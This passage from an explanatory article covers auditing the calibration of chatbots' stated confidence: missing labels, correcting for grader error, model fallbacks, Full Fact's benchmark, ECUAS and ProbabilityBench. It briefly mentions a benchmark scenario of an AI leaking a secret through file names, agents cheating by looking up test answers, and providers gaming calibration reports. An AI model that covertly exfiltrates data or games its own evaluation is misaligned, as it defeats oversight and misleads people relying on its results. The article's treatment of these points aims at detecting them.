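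The insurer may wait months for a disputed claim to be settled. Meanwhile, it can grade a sample by hand and compare those grades with the final decisions when they arrive. An auditor can avoid the wait by choosing questions that already have answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six commercial chatbots. Each day for 14 days, the researchers asked them 150 multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC News reporting in six regional services. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6% of the time, but performance dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. Asking the chatbots for their confidence in each answer would make this a calibration test with fast labels, though only for news.

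Some answers never get a label showing whether they were right. Suppose the insurer samples 100 answers marked 90% confident but learns the outcome of only 80, of which 72 were right. Accuracy among the known cases is 90%, but accuracy across the full sample could be anywhere from 72%, if all the missing answers were wrong, to 92%, if all were right. Customers who were wrongly told that they had no cover may never file a claim, so the missing answers could well be less accurate than the rest. A careful insurer would report the whole range or follow up some of the missing cases.

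Users mostly flag answers that seem wrong, so accuracy measured on flagged answers alone would be too low. The insurer can correct for this by also grading a random sample of unflagged answers. Suppose users flag 220 of 10,000 answers, and 200 of those are wrong. The insurer grades a random 500 of the other 9,780 and finds 41 wrong, or 8.2%, which implies about 802 errors among all the unflagged answers. That makes about 1,002 errors in total, so overall accuracy is about 90%, compared with 9% among the flagged answers.

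That took 720 graded answers and gave an interval of about ±2.4 points. A simple random sample of 720 would have given ±2.2 points, so flags add no precision here. Flags are more useful for finding new kinds of error. A sudden rise in flags can also be an early warning, although it might only mean that the button has become easier to find in the app.

Automated graders make grading cheaper but add errors of their own. When Estienne and colleagues checked trivia answers by hand, they found that errors in the automatic labels greatly affected how systems ranked. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. For answers that are truly right 90% of the time, the measured accuracy will be

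0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865,

so a perfectly calibrated model looks 3.5 points overconfident. At 50% confidence, the same grader makes it look 2.5 points underconfident. Grading more answers wouldn't help, because the error doesn't shrink with the sample.

If the two rates are known, the insurer can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1).

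This turns a measured accuracy of 0.865 into 0.90. People have to grade a few hundred of the same answers to estimate the rates, and the rates may differ by task. A grader from the same model family may also make the same mistakes as the model, and so mark as correct the errors the insurer most needs to find.

### Privacy and hidden changes to the service

To grade real answers, a person or another model has to read what users wrote. Removing names helps, but a description of an unusual illness can still identify a patient. Asking users to volunteer their conversations respects their wishes, but the sample could leave out the most sensitive subjects, where mistakes may be most harmful. Customers who opt out of data storage are also missing from a provider's sample.

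Privacy rules can also require a provider to delete conversations before the outcomes needed to grade them are known. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days, for example, can't grade an answer whose outcome is known only after 90. One solution is to keep only a short record of the claim to be checked, its confidence, the task and the model version. A business customer can do all the monitoring on its own systems, which may already hold the records and outcomes.

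Even good labels are hard to interpret if nobody knows which model produced the answers. A provider may update a model, change the default reasoning effort or pass some questions to an older model, as Anthropic does with certain questions to Claude Fable. Suppose the main model gives 91% of the answers marked 90% and is perfectly calibrated, while a fallback model gives the other 9% and is right only 70% of the time. Overall accuracy is

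0.91 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.70 = 0.882.

The average gap is less than two points, but it is 20 points for users whose questions go to the fallback model. If the service uses the fallback mainly for biology, biologists will get nearly all of those answers.

The provider can log the model, effort setting and any fallback for every answer, and group the calibration results by these details. Customers can do the same only if the provider shares this information. Customers can also choose a fixed model version where one is available, and regrade a sample of answers after every announced change. Asking the same questions every day may reveal unannounced changes, but only if the questions cover the affected subjects.

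### Full Fact's daily questions

Outsiders have started to test chatbots this way. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the first report from its benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. It plans to publish further assessments over the following year. In an earlier trial, chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

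Fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, a trade-press article drafted by an AI assistant, reports that five models were tested.

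Full Fact scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and admits its limitations. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

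Two of these weaknesses matter for calibration. A policy change can make a confident answer wrong overnight, even if the model and the question stay the same, so calibration results for such questions can quickly go out of date. An answer may also hold only in England, and the definition chosen in the first step of the procedure determines whether it counts as right.

Full Fact's results show that the answer a user gets may depend on the day they ask. But its criteria don't call for a numerical confidence, so the results can't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

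The small number of questions also limits what the results can say about accuracy in general. Suppose a model answered all 22 questions on all 70 days, giving 1,540 answers. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the sample is worth only

1,540 / (1 + 69 × 0.5) = 43

independent answers. Repeating questions is the right way to measure consistency, but an auditor who wants to measure calibration should spend most of the budget on new questions.

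### What newer tests add

In January 2026, Xia and colleagues proposed three tests of confidence that need no correctness labels. The first changes the wording of the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and checks whether confidence stays the same when the answer does. The other two sample ten answers to the same prompt. One checks whether answers with the same meaning get similar confidence, and the other checks whether answers with different meanings get different confidence.

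The researchers tried ten confidence methods on GPT-4o and ten open-weight models. Most methods did well on robustness to rewording and stability across equivalent answers, but badly on sensitivity, which measures how much more confidence varies between different answers than between equivalent ones. On SciQ, a set of science questions, stated confidence scored 0.99 for robustness and 1.00 for stability, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.03 for sensitivity.

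Low sensitivity, meaning that a model's confidence changes little when the proposed answer changes, can reveal miscalibration without an answer key. If a model gives 90% confidence to both "Vienna" and "Salzburg" as a person's birthplace, at most one can be right. Its average accuracy over the two answers is then at most 50%, so it is overconfident by at least 40 percentage points on that pair.

A high sensitivity score doesn't prove that a confidence method works. The score counts differences in either direction, so a method that is more confident in wrong answers can do well. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, random confidence values had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as P(True) on SciQ, but a stability of only 0.72, against 0.97 for P(True). An evaluator should therefore look at both scores. These tests are most useful for monitoring as an early warning on traffic that nobody has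 labeled yet.

**Penalty-based metrics.** ECUAS, which Estienne and colleagues introduced in May 2026, measures the penalty a user would incur by relying on a model's answers and confidence together. Accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and rejecting an answer, perhaps to have a person check it, carries a smaller one. The user accepts an answer if its stated chance of being wrong is below the rejection penalty. ECUAS averages the user's penalties over all possible rejection penalties, with weights set by a parameter n.

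With n = 1 and a large number of possible answers, the formula simplifies to

ECUAS₁ = error rate + Brier score.

This is also 1 minus the average reward that Damani and colleagues used to train models to state calibrated confidence. With n = 0, low rejection costs get the most weight, which suits cases where a mistake is much worse than a check. For an answer with confidence c, the loss is then

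1 − c if it is right, and 1 − c − ln(1 − c) if it is wrong.

The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.40 at 90% confidence and 4.62 at 99%. With n = 1, the penalties are 1.81 and 1.98, so the extra confidence adds little.

The main result is that the choice of metric often determines which confidence method looks best. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on 455 trivia questions, stated confidence was slightly better than token probability with n = 1 (0.113 against 0.121) but much worse with n = 0 (0.503 against 0.213). Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. However, a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the n = 0 score infinite, so an evaluator has to cap confidence slightly below 100%.

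ECUAS includes the error rate, so it can rank two services that give different answers. For that comparison, ECE needs an adjustment, such as ACE, to separate calibration from accuracy. But a rise in ECUAS can come from worse answers or worse confidence, so monitoring still needs separate figures for each. An insurer that knows what its own mistakes and reviews cost can add up those costs instead of using ECUAS's average.

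**Tasks with known probabilities.** Each real question has only one outcome, so a grader can't check whether 70% was the right confidence for a particular answer. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) solves this by simulating the world the questions are about. The model reads a memo about a scientific paper under review, a company that might default on its debts, or an AI system that might be leaking a secret through file names. The memo leaves out some of the information that determines the outcome, and the simulation gives the exact probability based on the information the memo includes. For one company with strong cash flow during a recession, the chance of default within a year is 12.3%.

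The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the model's probability equals the true one:

KL = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

where p is the true probability and q the model's. One simulated paper has an 86% chance of acceptance. A model that gives 80% gets a KL of 0.012, and one that gives 95% gets 0.059. Unlike ECE, this score penalizes a model for giving the overall average every time, because that is wrong for most individual memos.

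Dai and colleagues tested eight generative models and eight "decision models", including Jev and Perplexity Decider. They gave each model 25 memos with known outcomes before each test case. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks. Most of the models that offered the best quality for their price were decision models.

These results show how well a model estimates probabilities from examples, not how well it detects errors in its own factual answers. ProbabilityBench may be more useful for checking the monitoring tools. Dai and colleagues scored the true probabilities with a common measure of calibration across subgroups, and the measured error was above zero even though no forecast could have been better. An evaluator can score the true probabilities in the same way to find how much error to expect from a perfect model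 with a given method and sample size.

The researchers could also use the known probabilities to detect a form of cheating. Agents with access to the test answers could reach perfect accuracy by looking them up. When the researchers scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, average accuracy was lower than the best that someone who had only read the memos could achieve.

### A minimum public report

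A provider could publish a short table like this one for each common type of task, say every three months. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Share of questions | Answers graded | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 900 | 89% (87–91%) |
| 80% | 25% | 400 | 75% (71–79%) |
| 60% | 10% | 400 | 58% (53–63%) |
| Declined to answer | 5% | – | – |

From this, a customer can see that "95%" really means about 89%, and can calculate an ECE of 5.3 points for the answered questions. The table would need a few notes to be interpretable:

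- the model version, effort setting and share of fallback answers
- how the provider defined a right answer and obtained the confidence
- how it drew the sample, and how many labels are missing
- the grader's error rates, measured against people
- AUROC and Brier score, and any significant change since the last report

The most obvious objection to such a report is its cost. If a specialist needs ten minutes to grade an answer, grading the 1,700 in the table would take about 283 hours, or a week's work for seven people. That is a significant expense for one type of task, and legal or medical answers could take much longer. But a provider could start with its few most common tasks and use an automated grader for most of the answers, with people checking a few hundred. Providers already pay for misuse monitoring on a far larger scale.

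Providers might also game the figures. A model that always stated its average accuracy as its confidence would have an ECE near zero, which is why the report includes AUROC. A provider could choose an easy task or a favorable week, so it should publish its sampling rules in advance. It could also grade its model's answers generously, which an outside auditor could catch by regrading a random subset. If the provider had wrongly marked 5% of the answers as right, an auditor who carefully checked 100 of them would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such error. According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there is wide support for giving outside auditors access to AI companies' systems. Auditors would need that access here to check whether the provider's sample was random.

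Such a report could disclose traffic, and the risk is greater for narrow tasks than for broad ones. If only a few companies use a model for marine insurance, a table for that task could reveal their business. Broad categories such as "insurance" or "law" would mostly avoid this, and the provider could leave out any group with few customers. The table contains no text from conversations. If the share of questions at each confidence level were also too sensitive, the provider could drop that column. Customers could then still see how often answers marked 95% are right, but could not calculate the overall expected calibration error (ECE).
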